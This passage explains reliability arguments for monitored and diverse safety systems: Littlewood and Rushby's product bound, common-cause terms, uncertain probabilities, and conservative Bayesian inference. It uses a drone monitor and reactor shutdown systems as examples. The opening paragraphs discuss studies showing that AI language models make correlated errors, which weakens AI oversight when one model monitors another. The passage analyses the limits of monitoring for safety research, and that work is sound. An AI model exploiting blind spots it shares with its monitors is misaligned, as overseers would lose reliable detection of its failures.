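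Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar models are after adjusting for their accuracy. Two models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82 per cent of questions even if their errors are independent. Their measure subtracts the agreement expected by chance and divides the result by its maximum possible value, so it is 0 for independent models and 1 for models that always agree. It also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. They applied it to 130 models on two sets of difficult questions, MMLU-Pro and Big Bench Hard. When they compared models of similar accuracy from different developers, they found that the more accurate models made more similar mistakes.

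Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity between models on harder questions. They doubt that the difficulty models, in which some questions are hard for every model, explain why similarity increases with ability. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* gives difficulty a much larger role among copies of one model. It reports a 2026 experiment in which three copies of a model each judged the same teammate. All three were wrong together between 3.5 and 18.6 times as often as independence predicts, depending on the model. A calculation that used only the difficulty of each case and the model's accuracy gave between 3.8 and 11.2 times. The findings are compatible, because Goel and colleagues were asking why similarity increases with ability, not why errors coincide at all. Copies of a model also share habits, and most of them chose the first option on the list when they had no useful information.

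For a pair of safety systems, the most relevant measurement is how often the models fail on the same question, whatever answers they give. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, a company preprint, measured this for 15 recent models and found an average correlation between the errors of two models of 0.46 on a mixed set of questions and 0.38 on a harder set. Much smaller correlations are enough to spoil the multiplication. If two systems each fail with probability $p$ and their failures have correlation $\rho$, then

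$$P(\text{both fail}) = p^2 + \rho\,p\,(1-p).$$

In the example with 10 per cent hard demands, the correlation is only 0.009, yet both systems fail together ten times as often as the product of their failure probabilities. With a correlation of 0.46, two systems that each fail on one demand in 1,000 would fail together on about one in 2,200, so the second system would prevent only about half of the failures. This calculation is only an illustration, because the models in these studies miss far more than one question in 1,000, and nobody knows whether the correlation would stay the same for systems that fail so rarely.

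Chen also tested 67 models from 21 providers on a set of mathematics problems, and all 67 were wrong on the same 17 problems, or 5.2 per cent of the set. If each model had missed half of the problems independently, the chance of all 67 missing a given one would have been less than one in $10^{20}$. But 17 problems is a small sample, and a mistake in the answer key would also make every model look wrong. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports an audit of the answer key for a different set of questions, which asked for rough numerical estimates. The audit found possible mistakes in the key for 5.5 per cent of the questions, and removing those questions changed the average errors by only about 5 per cent. The correlation between the errors of different models was 0.59, so averaging 30 models was about as useful as averaging 1.65 independent ones.

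### Measuring the dependence directly

An assessor could avoid assuming independence by testing two systems side by side and counting their joint failures. Knight and Leveson could do this because their programs failed often enough. To be 95 per cent confident that a pair fails together no more than once in a million demands, an assessor would need to see about three million demands without a joint failure. A single system with the same target would need the same test, so using two systems saves no testing. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the reliability that life-critical software needs, and that the other arguments for independence are too weak for anyone to take it for granted.

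A monitor that may be fault-free can avoid this problem, because whether it contains a fault does not vary from one demand to the next.

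## The product result, step by step

Littlewood and Rushby first derive their result for a pair of shutdown systems like those at Sizewell B, then adapt it to a monitored system that runs continuously. In the shutdown version, system A is complex and fails on a fraction $p_A$ of demands. System B is simple and contains a fault with probability $p_B$. In the monitored version, the monitor takes the place of B. The derivation treats both numbers as known, though in practice assessors are unsure of both.

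### From four cases to one

On any demand A either succeeds or fails, and B either is fault-free or contains a fault. This makes four cases.

| | B is fault-free | B contains a fault |
|---|---|---|
| **A succeeds** | No dangerous failure | No dangerous failure |
| **A fails** | No dangerous failure | Dangerous failure possible |

If A succeeds, the reactor shuts down whatever B does. If B is fault-free, the reactor shuts down whatever A does. Three of the four cases therefore contribute nothing, and the chance that the pair fails on a randomly chosen demand is

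$$P(\text{pair fails}) = P(A \text{ fails and } B \text{ is faulty}) \times P(B \text{ fails} \mid A \text{ fails and } B \text{ is faulty}).$$

Nobody knows the last factor. Littlewood and Rushby replace it with 1, which amounts to supposing that a faulty B fails on every demand on which A fails. No probability exceeds 1, so the replacement can only make the answer too high:

$$P(\text{pair fails}) \le P(A \text{ fails and } B \text{ is faulty}).$$

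The events "A fails on this demand" and "B is faulty" are independent once $p_A$ and $p_B$ are known, so the chance of both is the product of their separate chances:

$$P(\text{pair fails}) \le p_A \times p_B.$$

If A fails on one demand in 1,000 and B has one chance in 100 of containing a fault, the pair fails on at most one demand in 100,000.

Littlewood had already published most of this argument in a short note, *The use of proof in diversity arguments* (2000). He assumed, without proving it, that the two events were independent, and called this more plausible than independence between the failures of two ordinary systems. The 2012 paper showed that the independence follows when $p_A$ and $p_B$ are known.

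Littlewood also criticised the apparent justification for Sizewell B's target of $10^{-7}$, which multiplied the software's $10^{-3}$ by a probability of failure on demand of $10^{-4}$ for the secondary system. The defence was that $10^{-4}$ was very cautious for such a simple system, and that this caution would make up for any dependence between the two systems. Littlewood objected that caution about one system is very different from dependence between two, and that nobody can tell whether the caution outweighs the dependence without knowing how strong the dependence is. If $10^{-4}$ is instead the probability that the secondary system contains a fault, the product is still $10^{-7}$, and the argument no longer needs caution to offset dependence.

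### What a fault-free monitor guarantees

The derivation relies on the pair being safe whenever B is fault-free. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, a book chapter on the result, states this as a design assumption: the system does not fail dangerously if at least one of the two channels does not fail.

A plant can break this assumption even if B has no fault, because equipment between B and the control rods might lose a correct shutdown signal. Littlewood and Rushby therefore want the pair to consist of the two systems and as little else as possible. The drone has more equipment in this position, because the monitor's alarm must switch control of the motors away from the autopilot, and the fallback must then stop the drone in time. So the product limits how often a violation goes undetected, but not how often the drone ends up over the approach path for other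 reasons, such as a fallback that brakes too slowly.

A sceptic might also ask what happens if B is not quite fault-free but merely so reliable that nobody could tell the difference. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, worked this out. They call a system "quasi-perfect" if it fails on no more than some tiny fraction $\varepsilon$ of demands. If $p_B$ now stands for the probability that B is not even quasi-perfect, the bound becomes

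$$P(\text{pair fails}) \le \varepsilon\,(1-p_B) + p_A\,p_B.$$

We cannot multiply $\varepsilon$ by $p_A$, even though A must fail too, because the few demands that defeat a quasi-perfect B may all be demands that also defeat A.

The new term can therefore raise the bound considerably. For a reactor that expects about 100 demands in its lifetime, Zhao and colleagues suggest an $\varepsilon$ of about $10^{-4}$, which gives B a 99 per cent chance of meeting all of them. With $p_A = 10^{-3}$ and $p_B = 10^{-2}$, the bound is then about $1.1 \times 10^{-4}$, eleven times the original product. With $\varepsilon = 10^{-7}$ it is $1.01 \times 10^{-5}$, only 1 per cent above the original product. So the result still holds approximately for a monitor that is almost fault-free, but only if the monitor's failures are rare compared with the final figure the assessor wants to claim, not just compared with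 the failures of A.

### The assumption about a faulty monitor

Replacing the unknown factor with 1 looks unreasonable, because a real monitor with a fault would probably still work most of the time. If it caught 99 out of every 100 failures of the operational system, the true chance of a dangerous failure would be a hundredth of the bound. Littlewood and Rushby themselves call the assumption very conservative.

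A smaller number is hard to justify because the factor is the chance that a faulty B fails on a demand *on which A has failed*. The analysis of two ordinary systems fails because it needs the same kind of quantity. Tests of B alone show only how often it fails on demands in general. Suppose an engineer could establish that a faulty B fails on only one demand in 1,000, the same rate as A. If both fail on the same demands, the pair fails with probability $p_A \times p_B$, so the assumption does not overstate the risk. An assessor who knows only $p_A$ and $p_B$ cannot rule this case out, and so cannot claim a smaller bound.

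Because of this assumption, a better monitor does not always lower the bound. Suppose that each likely fault in a monitor would make it miss half of the autopilot's violations, and that a redesign reduces this to one in a hundred. The redesign makes the drone safer, but the bound does not change, because $p_B$ falls only when a fault becomes less likely.

### Why the independence step is sound here

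Zhao and colleagues explain the independence with two urns. One urn holds a ball for every demand that the plant could face, black if A fails on that demand and white otherwise. The other holds a ball for every program that the developers of B might have written, black if the program has a fault and white otherwise. Developing B means drawing one ball from the urn of programs. A demand is a ball drawn from the other urn, perhaps years later. Nobody would expect the colour of one ball to affect the colour of the other.

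The same idea can be drawn as a grid with 1,000 columns, one for each of 1,000 equally likely demands, and 100 rows, one for each of 100 equally likely versions of B. A fails on one demand, so that column is black, and one version of B is faulty, so that row is black. The black column and row cross in one of the grid's 100,000 squares. The pair can fail only there, so its chance of failing is at most one in 100,000.

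The calculation still holds when some demands are harder than others. For example, A may fail only when a leak is very slow. That determines which column is black, but every column crosses the black row once, so the count stays the same. The faulty version of B may also have trouble with slow leaks, but the pessimistic assumption already treats it as failing wherever A fails, so any similarity between the two systems' weak points cannot make the result worse.

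Two ordinary systems both certainly contain faults, and what matters is whether each fails on the demand that arises. The probability that both fail on the same demand depends on which demands are hard for each system, so the two failure probabilities alone do not determine it.

Learning that B has a fault does not change the chance that A fails on the next demand, and learning that A has failed does not change the chance that B has a fault.

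The second of these statements relies on the derivation's assumption that $p_A$ and $p_B$ are known. People often object that if the same company built both systems, a failure of A suggests careless work and makes B more likely to be faulty. But any carelessness is already reflected in both numbers, so a failure of A, expected once in 1,000 demands, reveals nothing new about the company. Zhao and colleagues agree that the events are not independent for someone who does not know the two numbers. That person may take a failure of A as a hint that the whole problem is difficult, and so have less confidence in B.

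The demands must also not depend on which version of B the developers produced. Demands caused by weather or leaking pipes meet this condition, but those created by an attacker who has found the monitor's fault do not.

### What the formula multiplies

The product combines two different kinds of quantity, and people can easily mistake it for the familiar but invalid product of two failure probabilities. The factor for A is a probability of failure on demand. The factor for B is the probability that it contains a fault anywhere, which is usually a much larger number than its own probability of failure on demand. Rushby, in *Reliability of Monitored Systems*, a set of slides, connects the two by splitting the monitor's failures according to whether it is fault-free. A fault-free monitor never fails, so what remains is

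$$P(B \text{ fails}) = p_B \times P(B \text{ fails} \mid B \text{ is faulty}).$$

A monitor that has one chance in 100 of being faulty, and would miss one demand in 1,000 if it were, has an overall probability of failure on demand of $10^{-5}$. The valid bound for the pair is also $10^{-5}$, and the pair does fail that often if the faulty monitor fails on the same demands as A. Multiplying the monitor's overall probability by $p_A = 10^{-3}$ would give $10^{-8}$ for the pair, which is too optimistic by a factor of a thousand.

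Multiplying reliabilities errs in the opposite direction and gives too low a figure. A works on 99.9 per cent of demands and B has a 99 per cent chance of being fault-free, so the product is about 98.9 per cent. This is the chance that A works *and* B is fault-free, but the plant is safe if either is true.

The book chapter on the result contains a subtler error. It describes the *probability* that A fails as conditionally independent of the *probability* that B is imperfect, but the independence is between the events themselves. When the two probabilities are known, they are fixed numbers. When they are unknown, an assessor's opinions about them may well be connected, as the chapter later explains.

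The result is also an upper bound, not an estimate. A pair with a bound of $10^{-5}$ may fail on one demand in ten million, or never. An engineer can't compare two designs by their bounds alone, because the design with the higher bound may fail less often.

Littlewood acknowledged in 2000 that using the probability that the secondary system contains a fault, instead of its probability of failure on demand, has a drawback. Engineers can in principle measure the probability of failure on demand by testing the system in realistic conditions, but they cannot directly measure the probability of a fault. But he argued that assessors rarely run such tests anyway, even for safety-critical systems. They rely on expert judgement about the analysis of the program and the quality of the process that produced it, and they could judge the probability of a fault in a similar way.

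He even thought that the stronger claim could be easier to believe. An assessor might accept that one system has a failure rate of zero but not that another has a failure rate of $10^{-9}$ per hour. The claim of zero rests on a logical proof that a simple system does what it should. The claim of $10^{-9}$ implies that the system has faults, and its makers would need an impracticable amount of evidence to show that these faults almost never cause a failure.

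### Systems that run continuously

The drone's autopilot does not wait for demands, so Littlewood and Rushby replace $p_A$ with a failure rate $f_A$, the expected number of times per hour that the autopilot breaks the safety requirement. In a very short interval $\delta t$, the chance that it does so is about $f_A\,\delta t$. A missed violation occurs if the autopilot breaks the requirement and the monitor stays silent. A monitor that stays silent at that moment must contain a fault, so

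$$P(\text{missed violation in } \delta t) \le P(\text{autopilot breaks requirement in } \delta t \text{ and monitor is faulty}) = f_A\,\delta t \times p_B.$$

Dividing by $\delta t$ gives

$$\text{rate of missed violations} \le f_A \times p_B.$$

The right-hand side is still pessimistic about faulty monitors, because it counts every violation that happens when the monitor is faulty, including those the monitor would catch.

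Suppose the autopilot brings the drone within 50 metres of the edge of its block once in 10,000 flying hours, a rate of $10^{-4}$ per hour, and the monitor has one chance in 1,000 of containing a fault. Then

$$10^{-4} \text{ per hour} \times 10^{-3} = 10^{-7} \text{ per hour},$$

or at most one missed violation in ten million hours on average. Only the first factor has a unit, so the answer is a rate. Multiplying the failure rates of two systems would give a number per hour *squared*, a sign that something has gone wrong.

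The product result greatly reduces the testing needed. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula for a system that has not failed, supporting a failure rate of $10^{-4}$ per hour takes about 10,000 failure-free flight hours, or about fourteen months with one drone always in the air. Supporting $10^{-7}$ the same way would take more than 1,100 years. The product replaces those years of testing with evidence that the monitor is very probably fault-free.

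The rate $f_A$ covers only violations of the requirement that the monitor checks. If the autopilot flies into a crane in the middle of the block, it has not violated that requirement, so the figure of $10^{-7}$ does not include the accident. The figure also excludes common-cause failures, such as a bad reading from the shared satellite receiver.

To measure $f_A$, one must also decide what counts as one violation. The drone may stay inside the margin for several seconds while the monitor reads its position dozens of times. These readings are far from independent and belong to one event. Zhao and colleagues make the same point about reactors, where a demand is the plant's whole course from when it first leaves safe operation until it shuts down, not a single cycle of the protection program.

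If demands arrive at a rate $d$, a pair of shutdown systems fails at a rate of at most $d \times p_A \times p_B$. With two demands a year, $p_A = 10^{-3}$ and $p_B = 10^{-2}$, the maximum rate is $2 \times 10^{-5}$ per year, or once in 50,000 years. For the drone, $f_A$ replaces $d \times p_A$ because the danger comes from the autopilot's own failures.

Guidelines for aircraft development recommended a similar division of effort before anyone had derived the rate version. According to Littlewood and Rushby, the guidelines suggest that a system can reach Level A, the most demanding level of assurance, if its monitor is developed to Level A and its operational system only to Level C. The rate formula provides a mathematical basis for such a rule, since a very small $p_B$ can compensate for a moderate $f_A$.

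### A whole service life

The bound for a single demand hides an advantage that appears only over many demands. Take again $p_A = 10^{-3}$ and $p_B = 10^{-2}$, and suppose that the pair will face 10,000 demands in its life. If B is fault-free, which has a probability of 99 per cent, the pair survives all of them. If B is faulty, the worst that can happen is that the pair fails whenever A does, and A is almost certain to fail at least once in 10,000 demands. For $T$ independent demands,

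$$P(\text{at least one failure}) \le p_B\,\big[1-(1-p_A)^T\big] \le p_B.$$

For 10,000 demands this is just under 1 per cent.

An ordinary system that fails on each demand independently with probability $10^{-5}$ matches the bound for the pair on a single demand, so a safety case that quoted only that figure would make the two look equally good. But the ordinary system's risk accumulates with each demand, and its chance of at least one failure in 10,000 demands is $1-(1-10^{-5})^{10{,}000}$, or about 9.5 per cent.

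| Demands in service life | Pair with a possibly fault-free B (at most) | Independent failures at $10^{-5}$ per demand |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.095% | 0.10% |
| 1,000 | 0.63% | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | 1.0% | 63% |

The two columns are nearly equal at first and separate only after about 1,000 demands, by which point A itself has probably failed. The difference is negligible for a single reactor. Bertolino and Strigini assume two demands a year for 30 years, or 60 in all, which would give about 0.06 per cent in both columns. The difference matters for fleets and for systems that face many demands.

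An ordinary system could match the pair over 10,000 demands only if it were ten times more reliable. In *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2018) calculate that, for 99 per cent confidence of no failures, a single system needs a probability of failure on demand of about $10^{-4}$ over 100 demands, $10^{-5}$ over 1,000 and $10^{-6}$ over 10,000.

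### If the monitor is faulty

The pair is less likely ever to fail, but it does not necessarily have fewer failures on average. Over 10,000 demands, the ordinary system has an expected 0.1 failures, and so does the pair if a faulty B is as bad as the derivation supposes. The ordinary system has roughly a 1 in 10 chance of failing, most likely only once, while the pair has a 1 in 100 chance of failing about ten times.

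In a fleet this concentration becomes extreme, because every drone carries a copy of the same monitor. Either all the copies contain a fault or none do. Suppose an operator has 500 drones, each flying 2,000 hours a year for ten years, for a total of ten million hours. With the rates used above, there is at most one chance in 1,000 that the fleet ever has a missed violation. If violations instead went undetected independently at $10^{-7}$ per hour, the chance would be 63 per cent. But the fleet's autopilots will break the requirement about 1,000 times in those ten years, and if the monitor does contain a fault, in the worst case it will miss all of these violations.

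A regulator may reasonably refuse to judge the system only by the one chance in 1,000. Strigini and Povyakalo give the example of aircraft software that has a 90 per cent probability of being fault-free but would cause a catastrophe on one flight in 100 if it were faulty. Hardly anyone would accept such software, so Strigini and Povyakalo want separate evidence about the faulty case, though this evidence need not show a rate anywhere near as low as $10^{-9}$ per hour.

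A monitored system has some of this protection built in. Even if the monitor is useless, the drone still has its autopilot, which breaks the requirement only once in 10,000 hours. This is a reason to keep $f_A$ low even if $p_B$ is tiny. Littlewood remarked that if the simple system were certain to be fault-free, engineers could stop treating the complex one as critical, but he did not expect this certainty in practice.

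The fleet would probably not go on flying through 1,000 missed violations either. It flies a million hours a year, so in the worst case the first missed violation would come after about four days on average. An operator who compared the flight records with the map would notice it and could ground every drone. A milder fault takes longer to appear but does less harm in the meantime. Strigini and Povyakalo calculate how much confidence an assessor can draw from a failure-free record without knowing how often a faulty version would fail. In their example, a safety-critical system in a car model has a 90 per cent probability of being fault-free. After the fleet has driven for a year without this system failing, the chance of another such year is more than 95 per cent, whatever the faulty version's failure rate. If the rate were high, the system would almost certainly have failed already, and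 if it were very low, another year would probably pass without a failure too. The worst case is a rate between these extremes, just low enough for the fault to have gone unnoticed so far.

An operator could also spread the risk by commissioning ten different monitors and installing each in a tenth of the fleet. If each monitor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being faulty, the chance that at least one is faulty rises to as much as 1 per cent. But a single faulty monitor exposes 50 drones instead of 500. The bound on the average rate of missed violations stays at $10^{-7}$ per hour.

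## When the two probabilities are themselves uncertain

The product result treats $p_A$ and $p_B$ as known numbers, but no assessor knows them. Tests of system A leave a range of plausible failure probabilities, and nobody can count the faulty versions of B that a development process would produce. The assessor therefore has to average the product over the values that $p_A$ and $p_B$ might have, and this average can be much larger than the product of their separate averages.

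Suppose an assessor of two shutdown systems is 90 per cent sure that the project was well run, in which case $p_A = 10^{-4}$ and $p_B = 10^{-3}$. The other 10 per cent of belief is in a badly run project, with $p_A = 10^{-2}$ and $p_B = 10^{-1}$. The average of $p_A$ is then 0.00109 and the average of $p_B$ is 0.0109, and multiplying them gives about $1.2 \times 10^{-5}$. But the average of the product is

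$$0.9 \times 10^{-4} \times 10^{-3} + 0.1 \times 10^{-2} \times 10^{-1} \approx 10^{-4},$$

which is over eight times as much. Nearly all of it comes from the badly run project, where both numbers are high together. In general,

$$E[p_A\,p_B] = E[p_A]\,E[p_B] + \mathrm{Cov}(p_A, p_B).$$

The independence the derivation relies on still holds within each project, but a failure of A is now evidence that the project was badly run. If A fails on a single demand, the assessor's probability that the project was badly run rises from 10 to 92 per cent, and the probability that B is faulty rises from about 1 to 9 per cent.

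Littlewood and Rushby argue that beliefs about the two systems should be connected only through something the systems have in common. In their view, finding in tests that A often fails on slow leaks, for example, shouldn't weaken anyone's confidence that B is fault-free, because a mechanically checked proof covers slow leaks as thoroughly as all other demands. But A might also fail because its engineers misunderstood the safety requirement, and B's engineers may have misunderstood it in the same way.

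Bad management is harder to fit into this argument, because it can raise both probabilities even if the systems share no equipment and nobody has misunderstood the requirement. An assessor who accepts the argument would have to count bad management as a common cause.

### A term for common causes

Littlewood and Rushby put everything that could affect both systems into one probability, $C$. If there is such a common fault, they assume the worst, which is that A is certain to fail and B is certain to be faulty. If there is none, they treat the assessor's beliefs about the two systems as independent and multiply the averages, $P_A$ and $P_B$. This gives

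$$P(\text{pair fails}) \le C + (1-C) \times P_A \times P_B.$$

With $C = 10^{-5}$, $P_A = 10^{-3}$ and $P_B = 10^{-2}$, the bound is about $2 \times 10^{-5}$, twice the simple product.

They think that the chance of a genuine common-cause failure could plausibly be as low as $10^{-7}$ for two shutdown systems that share almost no equipment. They choose the larger value so that $C$ also accounts for any remaining connection between the beliefs. The idea comes from *claim limits*, the lowest failure probabilities that an assessor will accept for any system, however good the evidence. British assessors commonly set the limit at around $10^{-4}$ or $10^{-5}$, and guidance for British civil nuclear plants recommends $10^{-5}$ for common-cause faults.

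Once the product is smaller than $C$, further work on either system achieves very little.

| $P_A$ | $P_B$ | Product | Bound with $C = 10^{-5}$ | Bound with $C = 10^{-7}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-3}$ | $10^{-2}$ | $10^{-5}$ | $2.0 \times 10^{-5}$ | $1.0 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| $10^{-3}$ | $10^{-3}$ | $10^{-6}$ | $1.1 \times 10^{-5}$ | $1.1 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| $10^{-4}$ | $10^{-3}$ | $10^{-7}$ | $1.0 \times 10^{-5}$ | $2.0 \times 10^{-7}$ |
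| $10^{-4}$ | $10^{-4}$ | $10^{-8}$ | $1.0 \times 10^{-5}$ | $1.1 \times 10^{-7}$ |

With $C = 10^{-5}$, making the product a thousand times smaller only halves the bound. Littlewood and Rushby suggest this may be a reason to distrust any claim of extremely high reliability that depends on a tiny probability of common causes. They also suggest their method may be too crude for such systems, because $C$ combines a probability that might really be tiny with an allowance for connected beliefs.

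The formula is also safe only if $C$ is large enough to cover the connection between the two probabilities, and a customary claim limit may be too small. In the example of the two projects, the covariance is about $9 \times 10^{-5}$. An assessor who set $C$ at $10^{-5}$ and multiplied the averages would get $2.2 \times 10^{-5}$, less than a quarter of the correct figure.

### Shared equipment in a monitored system

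For a monitored system, Littlewood and Rushby replace $C$ with a rate, $M_1$:

$$\text{rate of missed violations} \le M_1 + F_A \times P_B.$$

$M_1$ is the rate of missed violations caused by equipment that the operational system and the monitor share. $F_A$ is the operational system's average failure rate from all other causes, and $P_B$ is the probability that the monitor has a fault outside the shared equipment.

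In the drone, the autopilot and the monitor share a satellite receiver. Suppose that the receiver reports a badly wrong position once in 100,000 flying hours, and that one such error in ten takes the drone out of its permitted area unnoticed. $M_1$ is then $10^{-6}$ per hour. With the earlier figures of $10^{-4}$ per hour for the autopilot and $10^{-3}$ for the monitor, the bound becomes

$$10^{-6} + 10^{-4} \times 10^{-3} = 1.1 \times 10^{-6} \text{ per hour},$$

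eleven times the figure without the receiver. Even a monitor that was certainly fault-free would only reduce it to $10^{-6}$.

Giving the monitor its own receiver would help much more. An error in the autopilot's receiver would then be an ordinary failure of the operational system, and the monitor could detect it. $M_1$ would cover only events that cause errors in both receivers at once, such as jamming or signals reflected from a tall building. Radio beacons on the ground might protect the monitor from some of these events.

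Littlewood and Rushby argue that $M_1$ can be much smaller than $C$. Engineers build the operational system to meet detailed functional requirements, whereas the monitor checks a property taken directly from the safety case. They find it very plausible that an assessor's beliefs about two such different things are independent, so $M_1$ has to cover only sensors and other shared equipment, not dependence between those beliefs. Designers can improve or separate the shared equipment.

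They also think it likely that $M_1$ is much smaller than $F_A$, because failures of shared equipment are only some of the operational system's failures. But some can still mean most. If the operational system breaks the requirement at a total rate $F$, and shared equipment causes a fraction $s$ of these violations, the bound is

$$F\,\big[s + (1-s)\,P_B\big].$$

With $P_B = 10^{-3}$, shared equipment adds less to the bound than the monitor's possible faults only if it causes fewer than about one violation in 1,000. This condition is hard for a drone's receiver to meet, because a wrong position is one of the more obvious reasons for an autopilot to leave its block.

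The independence of beliefs is also doubtful, since one company may write both programs and manage both badly. Unlike $C$, $M_1$ does not cover mistakes in the safety requirement itself, such as an edge drawn in the wrong place, so an assessor who uses $M_1$ has to allow for them elsewhere in the safety case.

Shared equipment can include software. Littlewood and Rushby mention an October 2008 accident to an Airbus A330 near Learmonth, Australia, which resulted from a poor algorithm for removing spikes from sensor data. They take it as a reminder that processing sensor data can be a single point of failure in an otherwise diverse system.

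They also describe an emergency on an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London in February 2005. Two engines stopped because their tanks were empty, although there was plenty of fuel elsewhere in the aircraft. Two computers controlled fuel transfer between tanks, and the system let whichever it rated healthier send the commands. Both had known faults, and the one rated healthier could not send anything. A separate device monitored the fuel levels and generated a warning when they were low, but the computer that displayed warnings did not show it unless both control computers had failed. The warning therefore depended on the same mistaken health rating that had stopped the fuel transfer.

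Littlewood and Rushby reply that this was an unsuitable design, so it does not refute their argument about $M_1$. But they also suggest that the link was probably there to prevent false alarms, which is a sensible motive. Other designers will have similar motives, so an assessor can't assume that $M_1$ is small just because a system has a separate monitor.

### Multiplying the claims and adding the doubts

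Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013), in *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand*, avoid estimating the connection between the beliefs at all. They ask the assessor only for a claim about each number and the confidence attached to it. If the assessor has doubt $\alpha$ that $p_A$ is below some value $a$, and doubt $\beta$ that $p_B$ is below $b$, then

$$P(p_A\,p_B < a\,b) \ge 1 - (\alpha + \beta).$$

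An assessor can combine claims about the two probabilities by multiplying the bounds and adding the doubts. For example, an assessor might be 95 per cent confident that $p_A$ is below $10^{-4}$ and 90 per cent confident that $p_B$ is below $10^{-4}$. The doubts of 5 and 10 per cent add up to 15 per cent, so the assessor can be at least 85 per cent confident that the pair's probability of failure on demand is below $10^{-8}$.

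If both claims are true, the product is below $10^{-8}$, so it can be higher only if at least one claim is false. The chance of this is at most the sum of the two doubts, however they are connected. It is 15 per cent if the two claims are never false together, and 10 per cent if the claim about $p_B$ is false whenever the claim about $p_A$ is. The true confidence that both claims hold is therefore between 85 and 90 per cent, so ignoring the connection understates it by at most five percentage points.

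An assessor with several claims about each probability can combine them in pairs. In an example from Littlewood and Povyakalo, the assessor is 95 per cent confident that $p_A$ is below $10^{-5}$ and 99 per cent confident that it is below $10^{-3}$. The assessor is also 95 per cent confident that $p_B$ is below $10^{-2}$ and 99.9 per cent confident that it is below $10^{-1}$. The assessor can then claim that the product of the two is below $10^{-4}$ with 98.9 per cent confidence, below $10^{-6}$ with 94.9 per cent, or below $10^{-7}$ with 90 per cent.

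The rule does not limit how high the pair's probability of failure could be if a claim is false. Suppose that, for the assessor with 85 per cent confidence in $10^{-8}$, the 5 per cent of doubt about $p_A$ coincides with doubt about $p_B$, and that in this case A always fails and B is certainly faulty. The pair's average probability of failure is then about 0.05, or one failure in 20 demands. Littlewood and Povyakalo show that this is close to the worst possible average, which is usually about equal to the smaller doubt. If the two doubts never coincided, the average would be at most about $1.5 \times 10^{-5}$. A strong connection between the doubts slightly raises the assessor's confidence, but it can make the average probability of failure thousands of times higher.

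An assessor who needs the average must know more. One possibility is to state limits that the two numbers certainly do not exceed. Suppose that the assessor has 95 per cent confidence in claims of $10^{-5}$ for $p_A$ and $10^{-2}$ for $p_B$, and is certain that they are below $10^{-3}$ and $10^{-1}$. The average is then at most about $5 \times 10^{-6}$. (Littlewood and Povyakalo print $10^{-5}$, apparently through a slip in the arithmetic, since their formula gives the lower figure.)

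Another possibility is to state the average and spread of each belief, because

$$E[p_A\,p_B] \le \sqrt{E[p_A^2]\;E[p_B^2]}.$$

If each standard deviation is less than four times the average, this bound is less than 17 times the product of the averages. For the two projects, the bound is $10^{-4}$, which equals the average found earlier, so the beliefs in that example are as closely connected as their averages and spreads allow.

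The same inequality justifies a habit of some assessors, who multiply deliberately pessimistic figures to make up for a connection they cannot estimate. Littlewood and Povyakalo show that, for beliefs about $p_A$ and $p_B$, adding one standard deviation to each average before multiplying is pessimistic enough. Littlewood had rejected similar reasoning about the failures of two ordinary systems, where nobody knew how much caution was enough.

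Another of Littlewood and Povyakalo's bounds is not safe to use. They give $2 \times 10^{-6}$ for the pair when an assessor has the same 95 per cent claims of $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-2}$ and is certain that the average of each number is below its claim. But these beliefs allow a chance of nine in a million that both numbers equal 1, which alone contributes $9 \times 10^{-6}$, more than the bound. Zhao and colleagues later derived a bound of about $3 \times 10^{-4}$ for the same beliefs.

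Over a long service life, the connection between the beliefs matters much less. The chance that the pair ever fails is at most $p_B$, whatever $p_A$ is, so the assessor needs only the average of $p_B$ to bound it. In the example of the two projects, the bound is about 1.1 per cent for any number of demands. Littlewood and Povyakalo warn against calculating such a figure from the average for a single demand. Treating that average, $10^{-4}$, as an independent risk on each of 10,000 demands would give a 63 per cent chance of failure.

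### What failure-free running adds

An assessor should become more confident after tests and service without a failure. The usual method for updating beliefs is Bayesian inference, which revises a prior belief using new evidence. The prior belief must be expressed as a complete probability distribution, which few people can supply. *Conservative Bayesian inference* needs only a few statements about the prior belief. As *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) explains, it considers every distribution that agrees with those statements and uses the one that least supports the claim.

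Suppose the assessor's only prior belief is that a system is fault-free with probability $c$. If it is faulty, it fails on each demand with some unknown probability $\theta$. After $n$ demands without a failure, the chance of completing another $m$ is

$$\frac{c + (1-c)(1-\theta)^{n+m}}{c + (1-c)(1-\theta)^{n}}.$$

The worst $\theta$ is neither large nor tiny, as in Strigini and Povyakalo's car fleet example, and finding it gives a guaranteed minimum. The table shows this minimum for three prior beliefs when $n$ is large. The second column uses Littlewood and Strigini's formula for an observer who knows only the failure-free record.

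| Further demands | Record alone | $c$ = 50% | $c$ = 90% | $c$ = 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $n$ | 50% | 83% | 97% | 99% |
| $10n$ | 9% | 60% | 93% | 96% |
| $100n$ | 1% | 52% | 90% | 95% |

This reasoning underlies Bloomfield and Rushby's statement that an assessor with 95 per cent prior confidence can expect about $10n$ more hours without failure. The chance of running that long without failure is at least 96 per cent, compared with 9 per cent from the record alone.

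Most of this confidence comes from the prior belief, which alone guarantees a 95 per cent chance of surviving any period. The $n$ failure-free demands reduce the maximum chance of failure from 5 per cent to 3.6 per cent over the next $10n$ demands, and to 1.3 per cent over the next $n$. If the prior confidence should have been 50 per cent, the chance of surviving the next $10n$ demands could be as low as 60 per cent.

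Manufacturers can use the method to extend a claim year by year as a fleet grows. Bloomfield and Rushby report that Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of self-driving cars, criticises this practice when it is based only on tests and accumulated experience, but accepts it when there is justified confidence beforehand. Bloomfield and Rushby agree with him that the earliest users run a greater risk than later ones, but consider this ethical because the estimated risk is acceptable in every period.

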